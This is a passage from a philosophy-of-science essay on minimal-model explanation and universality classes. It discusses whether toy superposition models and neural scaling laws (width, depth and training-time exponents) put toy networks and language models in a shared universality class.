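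If details are irrelevant in this sense, adding them back to a minimal model should not change its basic behaviour. Goldenfeld's example is superconductors, metals that lose all electrical resistance when cold enough. Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer's 1957 theory replaces the complicated attraction between electrons with a single constant, V. The energy needed to break up a pair of electrons then depends on V through exp(−1/NV), where N is the density of available electron states. Later theorists added the vibrations of the crystal and the repulsion between electrons. William McMillan's formula includes both and has a more complicated exponent, which reduces to the original one when the attraction is weak. The additions make predictions for particular metals more accurate but keep the mathematical structure.

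For Goldenfeld, a minimal model is quantitatively accurate, but only about the properties that systems in a universality class share, so it is more than a rough approximation to be improved later. When he and his students worked out which universality class the onset of turbulence in a pipe belongs to, they did not try to predict the critical Reynolds number, which determines how fast a given fluid must flow in a given pipe before turbulence begins. That number is not universal, so a minimal model isn't meant to predict it.

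Goldenfeld also says that this view of minimal models is not open to philosophical debate, because it is what physicists do. This overstates the case; his examples show that physicists use such models successfully, but Lange could accept all of them and still hold that the models work because of the features they share with real materials.

### Flocks, sandpiles and colonies

Rice has since extended the account beyond fluids and magnets. *Modeling Multiscale Patterns* applies it to active matter, meaning collections of things that propel themselves, such as birds in a flock. In the 1995 model by Tamás Vicsek and colleagues, points move across a plane at constant speed. At each step, every point takes on the average direction of the points within a certain distance, plus a random error. When the points are crowded and the errors are small, they all end up moving the same way. The order parameter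 is their average velocity, which is close to 0 when they move in random directions and close to 1 when they form a flock.

Vicsek's group described the onset of flocking with power laws and measured exponents of about 0.45 for the noise and 0.35 for the density. These are weak evidence for a universality class, because critical exponents describe a continuous onset, and larger simulations by Guillaume Grégoire and Hugues Chaté later found that the onset of flocking is abrupt. Rice also has evidence from researchers who varied the details of the model. The collective behaviour stays in the same class whether each point follows everything within a fixed distance or a fixed number of neighbours, and wherever the points get their energy. The class does depend on the points propelling themselves and aligning with others nearby, on their number staying constant, and on the flock breaking a symmetry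 by settling on one direction.

Rice uses such cases to argue against the idea that we can explain a pattern by describing its instances more and more abstractly until only their common causes remain. Suppose one system shows the pattern because of features A and B, a second because of C and D, and a third because of E and F. The three pairs may share nothing that is enough to produce the pattern. The systems may instead belong to one class because of two further features, G and H, which each system realises in its own way. G and H are still common features, so Rice and his opponents disagree mainly about how scientists find them, and about whether the explanation must also show that A to F do not matter.

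Rice's other main example, the sandpile, suggests that one matching exponent is not enough to put two systems in the same class. In these models, grains drop one at a time onto a grid. When a site holds too many grains, it topples onto its neighbours and can set off an avalanche. S. S. Manna introduced a version in which grains topple in random directions, and believed that it belonged to the same class as the original. One exponent for avalanches is almost the same in both, 1.277 in Manna's version and 1.293 in the original. But another is 1.304 in one and 1.53 in the other, and researchers now assign the two models to different classes.

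Researchers studying bacterial colonies have used such a mismatch to find a better model. *Universality and Modeling Limiting Behaviors* recounts how Juan Bonachela and colleagues began with a class of growing surfaces whose edge roughness increases as the cube root of time. Several strains had similar exponents despite their microscopic differences, but one exponent did not reliably match the class. The researchers then replaced noise that varies from moment to moment with noise that stays fixed in place. This put their model in another class, whose exponents did fit. The model reproduced the growth without irregular cell shapes or long-range cell movement, so they concluded that neither is needed for the pattern.

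In this later work, Rice separates justifying the use of a model from explaining why its universality class exists. He argues that if a model and its target belong to the same class, scientists may use the model to find out what the behaviour depends on, even if no one knows why members of the class behave alike. This is a weaker requirement than the 2014 article's. By this standard, matching exponents could justify using a toy model to study a language model before anyone could explain the match. But matching exponents are only evidence of a shared class, and that evidence can mislead, as the sandpiles show.

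### What the questions require of toy superposition models

We can ask which features are necessary only after specifying the pattern they are supposed to explain. The pattern must be precise enough that measurements could contradict it, and "language models use superposition" is too vague for that. One candidate is that features begin to overlap once their activation probability falls below a certain value. Another is the inverse-width law, in which the part of the loss due to limited representation falls as 1/m, where m is the width of the layer.

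Anyone who proposes such a pattern then has to find out what it depends on. The inverse-width law might require sparse features, or it might only require many more features than dimensions, with directions that spread out evenly. Researchers can remove each condition in turn and see whether the exponent changes. But the sandpiles are a reason to compare more than one quantity, especially when the exponent is a simple number like 1, which very different processes could produce.

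The question about irrelevant details applies to every difference between the toy model and a language model. Leaving out attention or correlations between features does not show that they are irrelevant.

Batterman's parameter λ suggests a way to show that the details don't matter. For example, one could gradually raise the correlations between features from zero to the level found in text, or gradually replace the squared error with the loss that language models use. The pattern should survive each step, with at most a new coefficient. The test would also have to vary several details together, since changes that preserve the pattern separately may not preserve it in combination.

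Even a complete set of such experiments would resemble Michael Fisher's computer, because it would establish that the pattern is stable without explaining why. An explanation would require an argument, such as a calculation in which the details drop out as networks grow. That argument could use the renormalization group, or it could resemble Ronald Fisher's, which identifies the equilibrium a process must reach whatever path it takes.

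The remaining question is why such different systems share the properties that matter. The answer is trivial for the toy model, because the experimenter makes the features sparse and more numerous than the dimensions. Nobody does this for a language model, so if the pattern depends on sparse and numerous features, someone has to explain why a network trained on text would have them. Perhaps most of the things people write about come up rarely, and there are far more of them than a network has dimensions. One would have to establish this by studying language and training, since the toy model takes it for granted. An answer of Batterman and Rice's kind would instead show that a network without such features falls outside the class, so any network with the pattern must have them.

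## Critics of minimal model explanation, and the replies

Most of Batterman and Rice's critics accept their examples. They agree that we can learn about water from the lattice gas, a model fluid of hopping particles, and that renormalization is a good way to find out what matters near a critical point. They disagree about which part of this work is explanatory. If a model is explanatory because of the features it shares with its target, a toy superposition model might explain something about language models even if nobody shows that the two share a universality class.

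### Why doesn't water explain the lattice gas?

Marc Lange's first objection, in *On “Minimal Model Explanations”*, is that being in the same class is a symmetric relation. If it lets scientists explain how water flows by citing the lattice gas, it should also let them explain how the lattice gas flows by citing water. Lange points out that scientists never explain a simple model's behaviour by citing a messy real system.

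The standard example of such an asymmetry is a flagpole. When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a ten-metre pole casts a ten-metre shadow, and we can calculate either length from the other. But the pole explains the shadow and not the reverse, because the shadow depends on the pole. Povich (2016), in *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation*, argues that explanatory asymmetries in general come from asymmetries in dependence. Water and the lattice gas do not depend on each other, so Batterman and Rice cannot appeal to such an asymmetry.

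McKenna (2021), in *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, replies that Lange has mistaken what Batterman and Rice want to explain. They want to know why water, oil and the lattice gas all flow alike, and they explain this by showing that the differences among the three fade at large scales. Water and the lattice gas are both instances of this pattern, and neither explains the other, so there is no direction of explanation to account for.

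This answers the objection, but Batterman and Rice asked what makes a minimal model explanatory, and on McKenna's reading the model explains nothing by itself. McKenna also allows that once someone has delimited the class, scientists may use the model to explain how a particular fluid behaves. Lange's question then arises again, because water and the lattice gas still have the same status as members of the class.

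McKenna suggests that scientists prefer one of the two for contextual reasons. Replying to critics of his book *Leveraging Distortions* in a paper of the same name, Rice (2022) similarly thinks that much of the asymmetry comes from what an audience wants explained. That may be right for models, but it would make the direction of explanation depend partly on our interests, and in the flagpole case it doesn't seem to. The asymmetry is easier to explain on a common-features account, since the lattice gas represents water but not vice versa. Batterman did not discuss this objection when he answered his critics in 2017.

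### Is a shared class just another shared feature?

Lange also argues that Batterman and Rice's account risks becoming a version of the view it opposes, that a model explains by sharing features with its target. The systems in a universality class all flow to the same fixed point under renormalization. If that is why they behave alike, then the explanation relies on a feature they share.

*Taking Reductionism to the Limit* (Saatsi and Reutlinger, 2017) uses forces as a simpler analogy. Suppose two people push a cart in the same direction with forces of 3 and 4 newtons, and two others push an identical cart with forces of 2 and 5. No single push is the same in both cases, but the total force is 7 newtons in each, so the carts accelerate equally. The total is clearly a common feature. Flowing to a particular fixed point is a shared property in the same sense, though it takes far more work to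 discover.

McKenna's defence relies on how Batterman and Rice define their opponents. They distinguish how accurate a model must be from what makes it explanatory, and they call an account a common-features account if it gives the same answer to both questions. A defender can grant that all members of a class share a fixed point and still deny that this is a condition on the model's accuracy. The lattice gas flows to a fixed point without representing itself as doing so.

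The defence succeeds against the charge as Batterman and Rice would understand it, but it concedes most of what Lange wanted, because the explanation now relies on a property that the model and the fluid share. The remaining disagreement is over whether the property explains by itself or only together with the argument used to identify it. McKenna takes the second view and holds that citing the fixed point alone would explain very little.

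Batterman makes a similar concession. Lange had quoted the physicist Michael Fisher, who compared a good model to a political cartoon that captures a face by emphasising its most important features. Lange took this as support for the common-features view, and Batterman agrees. But he objects that it leaves out why those features are the important ones. He thinks that without knowing this, we can neither justify using the model nor explain why such different systems behave alike.

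### Must an explanation explain the features it cites?

Lange denies that we need such an answer. If someone explains the flow of a fluid by its symmetry, we may wonder why the fluid is symmetric, but leaving that question open doesn't make the explanation incomplete. Povich, who reached the same point independently, adds that demanding one leads to a regress. Nearly every explanation cites something that itself needs explaining, so Batterman and Rice have to say why we should stop asking where they do.

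McKenna replies that until we know why the pattern is so robust, the match between the lattice gas and real fluids could be a coincidence of the mathematics. We would not know how far to trust the match, so we could use the model to predict or investigate a fluid's behaviour but not to explain it.

The worry about coincidence is a good reason to find out whether the neglected details matter, but not to find out why fluids are symmetric. An engineer who knew only that molecular details make no difference to slow flow would know how far to trust the lattice gas without a theory of where the symmetry comes from. McKenna has therefore defended the question about irrelevant details, but not the question of why different fluids share their important features.

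Batterman's own reply is better because it treats the demand as part of explaining universality. He understands universality as the fact that critical behaviour depends on dimension and symmetry and almost nothing else, so citing dimension and symmetry to explain it only repeats part of that fact.

Rodriguez (2021), in *Idealizations and Analogies*, notes that explaining one fluid's critical exponent by its universality class assumes that the class exists. Lange's point holds for explanations of that kind, and Batterman's holds for explanations of why the class exists.

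Rice now limits the demand in much the same way. The philosopher Christopher Pincock had raised the case of a monopoly, which charges more and produces less than a firm facing competition. An economist can explain this from the firm's revenues and costs, and may add that the result holds whatever consumers earn. Rice agrees that the economist need not say why consumers' income is irrelevant, because the economist is not trying to explain why the pattern is stable across cases. In Rice's view, only explanations of universality have to show why the details do not matter. Other explanations need only show that the details do not matter, and only for those that someone might reasonably have expected to matter.

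### Apples, tomatoes and bowling balls

Povich doubts that renormalization can do even what Batterman and Rice need it to do. He thinks it shows that certain details are irrelevant, but not why. For example, the cerebellum has more neurons than the cerebral cortex yet appears to be irrelevant to consciousness, and we can know this without knowing the reason.

Renormalization also does not explain why systems share their important features. Water looks the same in every direction, but many liquid crystals do not, because their rod-shaped molecules tend to line up. The ordinary equations of fluid flow need extra terms to describe these liquid crystals. One has to study the molecules of each fluid to find out why water has this directional symmetry and the liquid crystals lack it.

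He is right about the liquid crystals. His complaint about irrelevant details is weaker, and he admits that for the lattice gas the line between showing that and showing why is blurry. Near a fixed point, a system's distance from it splits into several parts, and each round of averaging multiplies a part by

b^y

where b is the width of a block and y is a number that physicists can calculate for that part. With blocks three spins wide, a part with y = −1 shrinks to a third each round, while one with y = 1 triples. A detail is irrelevant if it affects only parts with negative y. This gives a reason for the irrelevance and a rate at which the detail fades, which is more than anyone knows about the cerebellum. One can still ask why y is negative, but if that question had to be answered too, Povich would be relying on the regress he objects to.

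Povich's other argument is that we do not need these answers. Apples, tomatoes and bowling balls all roll down a slope because they are roughly round. Their colour makes no difference, and we can know this without studying the physics of colour. We can also explain why they all roll even if there is no good answer to why fruit and bowling balls are both round. A model of a plain sphere explains it too, because it represents the one property that matters. Povich suggests that the same reasoning applies to fluids.

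Roundness explains why balls roll, but it doesn't explain why uniform solid balls of different masses and radii accelerate down a slope at the same rate. Such a ball, rolling without slipping down a slope of angle θ, accelerates at (5/7) g sin θ, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Mass and radius both appear in the equations of motion and then cancel, so the derivation shows why they are irrelevant. A thin hollow shell is just as round but accelerates more slowly, at (3/5) g sin θ. A list of shared features can therefore be complete for one question but incomplete for another. Critical exponents are numbers too, like these accelerations, and the molecular forces that drop out near a critical point act in every fluid, whereas a bowling ball's colour plays no part in how it rolls.

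Povich holds that a model explains a behaviour if it accurately represents all and only the features on which the behaviour depends. Following the philosopher James Woodward, he holds that such a model explains by letting us answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. In his view, scientists use renormalization to discover and demonstrate which features the behaviour depends on, and it is not a separate kind of explanation.

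He also observes that biologists would need another method, and that Batterman and Rice do not say what it is. In *How Theoretical Explorations Explain*, Casini and Dardashti similarly deny that renormalization gives a general account of how minimal models explain. Neither Batterman's reply to his critics nor McKenna's defence discusses Povich. Rice's reply only partly answers Pincock's objections.

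### What the exponents depend on

Reutlinger (2016), in *Do Renormalization Group Explanations Conform to the Commonality Strategy?*, argues that these explanations do conform, meaning that they work by identifying properties that very different systems share. Batterman objects, as he does to Lange, that naming those properties is not enough. Reutlinger and Saatsi then gave a fuller account that partly meets this objection.

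Saatsi and Reutlinger point out that Landau's theory already treated molecular details as irrelevant. But it also wrongly treated the number of dimensions as irrelevant, giving β a single value that is correct only above four dimensions. They argue that physicists still needed to explain why universality is limited, with exponents that vary with dimension and symmetry but with little else.

On their view, an explanation must at least let us infer the behaviour and show how it would have differed if certain things had been different. Renormalization does both. For instance, it shows that a system would be in another class if it had a different number of dimensions, if its order parameter had a different symmetry, or if its particles interacted over sufficiently longer distances. Dimension here depends on how the spins are connected, so a solid magnet made of thin slabs that do not interact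 with one another counts as two-dimensional.

The fixed point belongs to an infinitely large system, and no real magnet is infinite. In Saatsi and Reutlinger's account, the exponents do not depend on the fixed point, but it is indispensable for working out what they do depend on.

Saatsi and Reutlinger's account has much in common with Batterman's, since both require physicists to derive the dependence on dimension and symmetry. It also has room for irrelevance, because "the exponent would have been the same with different molecular forces" is also a fact about what would have happened. The remaining difference appears in Fisher's example of the huge computer. By running it on enough materials, we could infer each exponent and how it varies with dimension and symmetry. That would seem to satisfy both of Saatsi and Reutlinger's conditions, yet Fisher and Batterman think it would leave us without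 an explanation. Saatsi and Reutlinger present their conditions as necessary, not sufficient, so they could add another that the computer fails. But that condition would have to concern how the answer was reached, which is what Batterman has been asking for.

Renormalization works because the space of possible systems contains fixed points that attract large regions of it. Someone might want this explained in terms of particles and their interactions, but Saatsi and Reutlinger are unsure what such an explanation would have to look like.

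### Are these explanations causal?

Many philosophers treat renormalization as a standard example of explanation without causes. In *Universality Caused*, Sullivan argues that they have not justified this conclusion, because nobody has ruled out that renormalization explanations are causal and the burden of proof lies with those who say they are not. Her claim is weaker than her title suggests, since she does not try to prove that the explanations are causal.

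She contrasts renormalization with an example that she grants may be non-causal. A father cannot share 23 strawberries equally among three children without cutting any, because 23 is not divisible by three, and the explanation doesn't depend on any facts about strawberries. Renormalization starts from a formula for the energy of interacting spins, which her opponents accept as causal information. Each round of averaging then gives a coarser description of the same system.

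Reutlinger argued that the finer and coarser formulas do not follow each other in time, so neither can cause the other. Sullivan replies that this is true of every abstraction. Moving from individual molecules to the ideal gas law is not an event either, yet the law can be part of a causal explanation of why a glass broke. An explanation that compares different systems can also be causal. Golden moles and marsupial moles are not closely related, but both are blind and have similar fur and claws. Biologists explain the resemblance causally by the animals' similar habitats, leaving out the separate history of each.

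Rice in effect replies to Sullivan when he answers a similar argument from Jay Odenbaugh. He says that an explanation can contain some causal information without being a causal explanation, and that the test is whether the features on which the pattern mainly depends are causes. The exponents are a difficult case for Sullivan under this test, because they depend on the number of dimensions of space, which is hard to think of as a cause.

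Povich decides case by case whether a common feature is a cause, which seems the most sensible policy. He imagines injecting every male in a population with a substance that only speeds up metabolism, so that males take more resources to raise. Over many generations the sex ratio would shift, so the difference in resources needed to raise sons and daughters is plausibly a cause of the ratio. We cannot intervene on the conservation of momentum in a comparable way. But he thinks both are explanatory, so a common-features account does not depend on Sullivan being right.

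### Starting from the shared symmetry

One way to carry out renormalization is to start with individual spins and average over blocks of them. The field-theoretic version starts with the order parameter, treated as a quantity that varies smoothly through space, and a single energy formula for a whole class of systems. For the class that includes fluids and the Ising model, this formula contains only even powers of the order parameter, so reversing the order parameter's sign everywhere leaves the energy unchanged. All systems in the class share this symmetry.

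Alexander Franklin, building on work by Paul Mainwood, argues that the field-theoretic version of renormalization explains universality and that block averaging does not. This fits the common-features view, because that version starts by assuming a feature that the systems share.

Batterman replies that this account assumes what it should explain, because its formula already omits the molecular details that distinguish a fluid from a magnet. Someone must first show that the formula applies to both, and he thinks block averaging does this. He also calls it a myth that there are two kinds of explanation here.

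He is right that the formula needs a justification, and Fisher described relating it to atoms as a separate study. But the field-theoretic version does not assume everything, because physicists can add further terms to the formula and calculate whether they shrink. Block averaging also has gaps, as Batterman concedes that choosing the strengths of the interactions between blocks is partly an art, with no explicit recipe.

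### The critics' reading of toy superposition models

These philosophers are not writing about neural networks, but their view is easy to apply to them. It implies that if the toy superposition model explains why language models store features in overlapping directions, it does so because the two share three properties that make a difference: sparse features, a layer with fewer dimensions than there are features, and a nonlinearity that can remove some of the interference.

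Changing any one of the three can change whether features overlap in the toy model, so we can use the model to answer Woodward's questions about what would have happened if things had been different. The toy model answers them more directly than the lattice gas does, because an experimenter can change each of the three separately. It is therefore natural to call them causes, whether or not one also counts the number of dimensions of space as a cause.

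The boundary in the two-feature calculation fits this reading well. It exists because features interfere only when both are active. This holds for any independent features, as long as overlap does no harm when only one is active. For rare enough features, the loss is then about A p if the network leaves one out and B p² if it stores both. The positive numbers A and B depend on the importance of the features and the values they take, but for any A and B, overlap gives the lower loss once p is small enough.

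We can check this by changing the values that active features take. When those values were random between 0 and 1, the boundary for two equally important features was at p ≈ 0.57. If an active feature always has the value 1, leaving one feature out and guessing its average gives a loss of p(1 − p). Storing the two in opposite directions gives a loss of 2p², because they cancel when both are active and the network misses both. Storing both is therefore better when p is below 1/3. The boundary moves from about 0.57 to 1/3, but it still exists for the same reason.

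This is the critics' strongest case. The explanation is short, needs no renormalization, and applies to any network that meets its conditions. It also lets us identify cases where sparsity would not favour overlap. If two features always appeared together, for example, both would be active with probability p instead of p². The critics don't have to explain why most things people write about are rare, just as Povich doesn't have to explain why apples are round.

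### What a defender would still want explained

Batterman and Rice's defenders could accept every step of that calculation and say it supports their view. The comparison of p with p² is convincing because it shows that A and B stop mattering to the outcome as p shrinks, which is a small argument that details are irrelevant. Like Ronald Fisher's argument about sex ratios, it shows that the result is the same across many different cases. On their view, the explanation is this argument rather than the list of three shared features.

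However, the argument covers only the details that go into A and B, and does not show that attention, many layers or next-token prediction make no difference. A critic cannot dismiss these as optional questions, because Povich's account requires a model to represent all the features that matter. Anyone who says that exactly three features matter has to show that the others can be left out. Povich and Batterman would therefore want the same evidence about language models, although Povich would call it evidence for the explanation and Batterman part of it.

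The number of features is one detail that could matter. The two-feature calculation relies on inputs where only one feature is active. In a network with 10,000 independent features, each active on one input in a thousand, about ten are active on a typical input. Any two given features are still rarely active together, but when a given feature is active, the chance that it is the only one is less than one in 20,000. Whether overlap helps then depends on how many features are active at once and how strongly their directions overlap, neither of which the two-feature calculation includes.

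A defender would also want more than the three shared features to explain a number, such as an exponent that toy models and language models have in common. Those features may explain only why directions overlap at all, just as roundness explains why things roll but not why two balls accelerate equally.

Morita, in *Universality as Presupposed and Recovered Simplicity*, contrasts the ideal gas law, whose simplicity comes from strong idealizations built into the model of the gas, with critical phenomena, where renormalization recovers the simplicity. By this standard the toy model is closer to the ideal gas, because the experimenter builds in its separate, sparse features. Batterman's complaint about the field-theoretic formula applies here too, because starting from a description that already omits so much needs justification.

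Lange and Povich could reply that an explanation need not explain its own premises. That is a fair answer to someone who asks why a language model's features are sparse, but not to someone who doubts that the model has separate, sparse features. If it has none, the toy model and the language model lack the first of the three features that the explanation requires them to share, and the critics' explanation fails by their own standard.

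## The case that toy models and language models share a universality class

Sparse features, a narrow layer and a nonlinearity can explain why features overlap. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore add a number that toy models and language models might share, the exponent relating loss to width. They argue that when a network stores far more features than it has dimensions, the part of its loss due to limited representation is inversely proportional to its width for a wide range of data. *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) combines this law with two others and proposes that today's language models form a universality class.

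### Two changes to the toy model

In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, features differ in importance. In the newer version, they are equally important but differ in how often they occur. Feature i is active with probability p_i, and when active it takes a random value between 0 and 2. In most of the experiments, p_i falls as 1/i^α, where i is the feature's rank by frequency. All features are equally common if α is 0, while if α is 1, the tenth most common feature occurs a tenth as often as the most common one. The probabilities add up to the activation density E, the average number of features active at once, which is usually 1.

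The other change lets the experimenter control how many features the network represents. Weight decay, a common part of training, shrinks the weights slightly at every step, and enough of it shrinks the directions of rarer features to almost nothing. The three researchers also used negative weight decay, which pulls every direction towards length 1 and so keeps even the rarest features. They could therefore use the same data to compare weak superposition, where the network represents only the most frequent features (ideally m of them), with strong superposition, where it represents all n features with overlaps. At the same width, networks with stronger superposition had a lower loss.

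In the weak regime, nearly all the loss comes from the features that the network leaves out. The square of a random number between 0 and 2 is 4/3 on average, so leaving out feature i costs 4p_i/3. If the network represents the first m features and p_i falls as 1/i^α, with α above 1, the total cost of the rest falls as

1/m^(α − 1)

as long as there are many more features than dimensions. With α = 1.2, a network ten times as wide still has 63% of the loss. If the frequencies do not follow a power law, neither does the loss. The distribution of frequencies is thus a relevant detail in the weak regime, because changing α changes the exponent.

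### Packing directions into m dimensions

The strong regime depends on a fact about geometry. Suppose a network gives n features directions of length 1 in m dimensions, where n is larger than m. The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them. However the network arranges the directions, the average squared overlap between different ones is at least

(n − m) / (m(n − 1))

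To see why, we can write all the overlaps in an n-by-n table, including each direction's overlap of 1 with itself. Because the directions lie in m dimensions, the table has at most m non-zero eigenvalues, and these add up to the sum of its diagonal, which is n. The squares of the entries add up to the same total as the squares of the eigenvalues. This total is at least n²/m, its value when m eigenvalues each equal n/m. The diagonal contributes n, so the n(n − 1) entries off the diagonal contribute at least n²/m − n. Dividing this by n(n − 1) gives the bound. Three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane meet it exactly, with squared overlaps of 1/4.

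When n is much larger than m, the bound is close to 1/m. For 50,000 features it is about 0.00098 at a width of 1,000 and 0.00048 at a width of 2,000, so doubling the width roughly halves it. Directions chosen at random have an average squared overlap of 1/m, or 0.001 at a width of 1,000, which is only about 2% above the bound. This helps explain why the details of the data might not matter much. As long as the directions spread out through the space, their average squared overlap will be close to 1/m.

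When one feature is active, the readout of every other feature picks up a signal proportional to its overlap with the active one, typically about 1/√m for width m, or 0.03 at a width of 1,000. A negative bias of about that size removes most of these signals, but it also lowers the readout of the active feature by the same amount. Because the loss squares the errors, the contributions from both kinds of error fall as 1/m. The bias and the ReLU can make the loss much smaller, but they do not change the exponent.

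This argument is a heuristic for inputs with a single active feature, and the three researchers say that they did not solve the toy model rigorously. Guo and colleagues later developed an approximate theory for many active features, all equally frequent. They treat the interference in each readout as random noise with a bell-shaped distribution, whose variance is proportional to E/m. When E is large, m much larger and n much larger still, the total loss over all features is roughly

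L ≈ (2/3) (E²/m) ln(n/E)

The logarithm appears because the bias has to keep noise out of the readouts of all the inactive features, and it has to be more negative when the ratio of inactive to active features is higher. Everything except m goes into the coefficient. The theory slightly overestimates the loss of trained networks because training reshapes the noise so that less of it gets past the ReLU. This gap shrinks as the ratio of features to width grows.

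### What the toy experiments found

The largest networks in the 2025 experiments had 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024. They were trained on three kinds of data. The frequency of features fell exponentially with rank i in the first, as 1/i^1.2 in the second, and linearly in the third. In the weak regime, only the second produced a power law. In the strong regime all three did, with nearly the same exponent despite their very different distributions: 1.01 ± 0.05, 1.0 ± 0.1 and 0.89 ± 0.05. The third exponent is below 1 by a little over twice its stated uncertainty, and the fits for the second and third leave out the two narrowest networks.

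A second set of networks had 1,000 features and widths from 10 to 100, with α between 0 and 2. In the weak regime, the networks closest to the ideal case had exponents of about α − 1. In the strong regime, the exponent stayed near 1 until α reached about 1.5 and then rose. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* sums up the strong regime in a rule:

exponent ≈ max{1, 2(α − 1)}

The second term also comes from geometry. At most m(m + 1)/2 directions in m dimensions can all overlap equally, so the three researchers expected about m²/2 features to have small overlaps. Roughly as expected, about m²/2 features in the trained networks, mostly the more frequent ones, had vectors longer than 1 and squared overlaps close to the bound, while the rest overlapped more. If the loss came mostly from features beyond the first m²/2, it would fall as 1/m^(2(α − 1)), by the same sum as in the weak regime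 but with m²/2 in place of m.

The rule is strange because when a loss is the sum of two power laws, the slower one dominates at large widths, but this rule selects the faster. The researchers call it an observation and suggest that, on very uneven data, training reduces the errors on frequent features so much that errors on rare features account for most of the remaining error. They cannot predict where the change happens.

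The rule also depends on the range of widths. In networks wide enough for m²/2 to exceed the number of features, the exponent was again about 1 for α below 1.5, but above 1.5 it rose less than the rule predicts. If we count each token in a vocabulary of 50,000 as a feature, a language model passes this point at a width of about 316, so these wider networks are probably the better comparison. The inverse-width law therefore seems to end near α = 1.5, though what replaces it is less clear. Token frequencies in text have an α close to 1, within the range where the law holds.

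In a related experiment, *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) reports a steeper exponent of 1.30 ± 0.01 for widths from 32 to 512 and describes the loss as roughly inverse to the width. That description is generous if exponents define the class, because an exponent of 1.30 means that doubling the width leaves 41% of the loss instead of 50%. The slope may be steeper because the geometric bound itself falls faster than 1/m once the width is no longer small compared with the number of features. With 1,024 features, for example, the bound would have an average exponent of 1.24 over the same widths. A fitted exponent is therefore hard to interpret unless the features greatly outnumber the dimensions.

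### Density changes the coefficient, up to a point

The three researchers also varied the activation density E between 1 and about 7.5, with α fixed at 1. The loss was roughly proportional to E and the exponent stayed near 1, so density seemed to affect only the coefficient. Guo and colleagues' formula contains E² instead of E, but that also affects only the coefficient.

Density does affect where the law begins. Guo and colleagues found that a network leaves some features out, even when all are equally frequent, until its width m reaches a critical value of order E ln(n/E). Below that width the loss falls slowly as m increases, and above it the loss falls approximately as 1/m. With n = 10,000 features and E = 50 active on average, the expression gives 265, and their trained networks represented every feature from a width of about 350. Raising the density at a fixed width can therefore take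 a network out of the region where the law holds.

Guo and colleagues' results also address the objection that the 2025 experiments forced the network to keep every feature by pulling each feature's vector towards length 1. They used no positive or negative weight decay, and wide enough networks still represented all the features. Leaving a feature out adds a fixed amount to the loss, whereas the interference from storing it shrinks as the width grows, so at some width storing every feature gives a lower loss.

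They also tried mildly uneven feature frequencies. Their simplest formula predicts that this won't affect the loss, but the trained networks had a lower loss because frequent features got more room. The critical width also increased. The theory evidently predicts the exponent better than the coefficient.

### Three exponents for language models

The inverse-width law covers only one part of a language model's loss. Liu and Gore write the whole loss as

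L = c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L₀

where τ is training time, counted so that steps with a higher learning rate count for more, and ℓ is the number of layers. L₀ is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The first three terms stand for incomplete training, limited representation and limited processing of what the model represents.

The exponent of 1/3 comes from softmax, the function that turns a network's output scores into probabilities. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive it in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* for a one-layer network that learns to match a target distribution. If the target is peaked, with most of the probability on a few outcomes, the network has to make the spread of its scores, β, very large. Once β is large, but still far below its target value, the loss is about c/β for some constant c. Training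 increases β at a rate proportional to the slope of the loss, which is c/β², so β³ grows in proportion to training time τ. The loss therefore falls as 1/τ^(1/3), and halving this part of it takes eight times as much training.

Liu and colleagues compare this result to universality in physics because the derivation needs only the leading term of an expansion, and most other properties of the data affect only c. The exponent also stayed at 1/3 in experiments with power-law data, extra layers and handwritten digit recognition, but the power law disappeared when the target distribution was flat. The derivation assumes that the network's weights already point in the right direction and only need to grow. In some experiments the weights mainly rotated instead, and the exponent was still 1/3, which the researchers cannot fully explain.

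The depth law comes from averaging. If ℓ layers make similar corrections with independent errors, the squared error of their average is proportional to 1/ℓ. A toy network can also give 1/ℓ³ if its layers approximate a smooth process in small steps. Liu and Gore choose 1/ℓ because it fits language models better, so the toy analysis alone does not determine the exponent.

Liu and Gore define a universality class of scaling laws by its exponents, so a change to the data or the architecture that alters only the coefficients leaves a model in the same class. They expect mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, to keep the same exponents as long as the three mechanisms still operate. *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* (Liu, 2026) also describes changes that might improve the exponents. For instance, layers that build on one another instead of averaging could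 make the loss fall exponentially with depth, and a model that first picked a small group of likely tokens might avoid the slow learning of peaked distributions.

| Part of the loss | Exponent | Proposed cause | What could change the exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited width | 1 | More features than dimensions, with all of them represented | Leaving most features out, or very uneven frequencies |
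| Limited depth | 1 | Layers that average out one another's errors | Layers that do different jobs in sequence |
| Limited training | 1/3 | Softmax learning peaked distributions | Flatter distributions to learn |

If the proposal is right, the two terms for model size together fall in inverse proportion to the cube root of the parameter count, because the number of parameters grows as m³ at the best ratio of width to depth. If developers also divide their computing power optimally between a larger model and more training, the avoidable loss falls in inverse proportion to the sixth root of computing power, so halving that loss takes 64 times as much computing power. Better data or a better design could still lower the coefficients, so Liu and Gore want researchers to study the coefficients next.

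They call the proposal a hypothesis that needs further verification. They support it with fits to the losses of several families of language models and contrast it with the more common view that the exponents come from power laws in the data.

### Is the toy superposition model a member?

By this definition, the toy superposition model is at best a partial member of the class, because it shares only one exponent with language models. It has no stack of layers, so it has no depth exponent. It also lacks the softmax that produces the training-time exponent, and the 2025 experiments did not study how its loss falls during training. The other exponents come from two other toy models.

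Liu and Gore could reply that each term has its own cause, so we can treat the width term separately. The class would then consist of systems whose representation loss falls as 1/m, including the toy model. But the case would then depend on the loss being a sum of the three terms. If poor representation also made the layers less accurate, the loss would contain a term that depends on both m and ℓ. Liu and Gore argue that such terms matter less and less in large, well-trained models. This is plausible, but they assume it rather than derive it.

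Defining a class by its exponents also means that placing a model in the class describes the model's exponents without explaining them. Any explanation has to come from the mechanisms behind the exponents. This definition uses "universality class" in the loose sense. The strict sense would require a fixed point and a counterpart to the averaging of spins, and nobody in this work proposes either.

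### Batterman and Rice's questions

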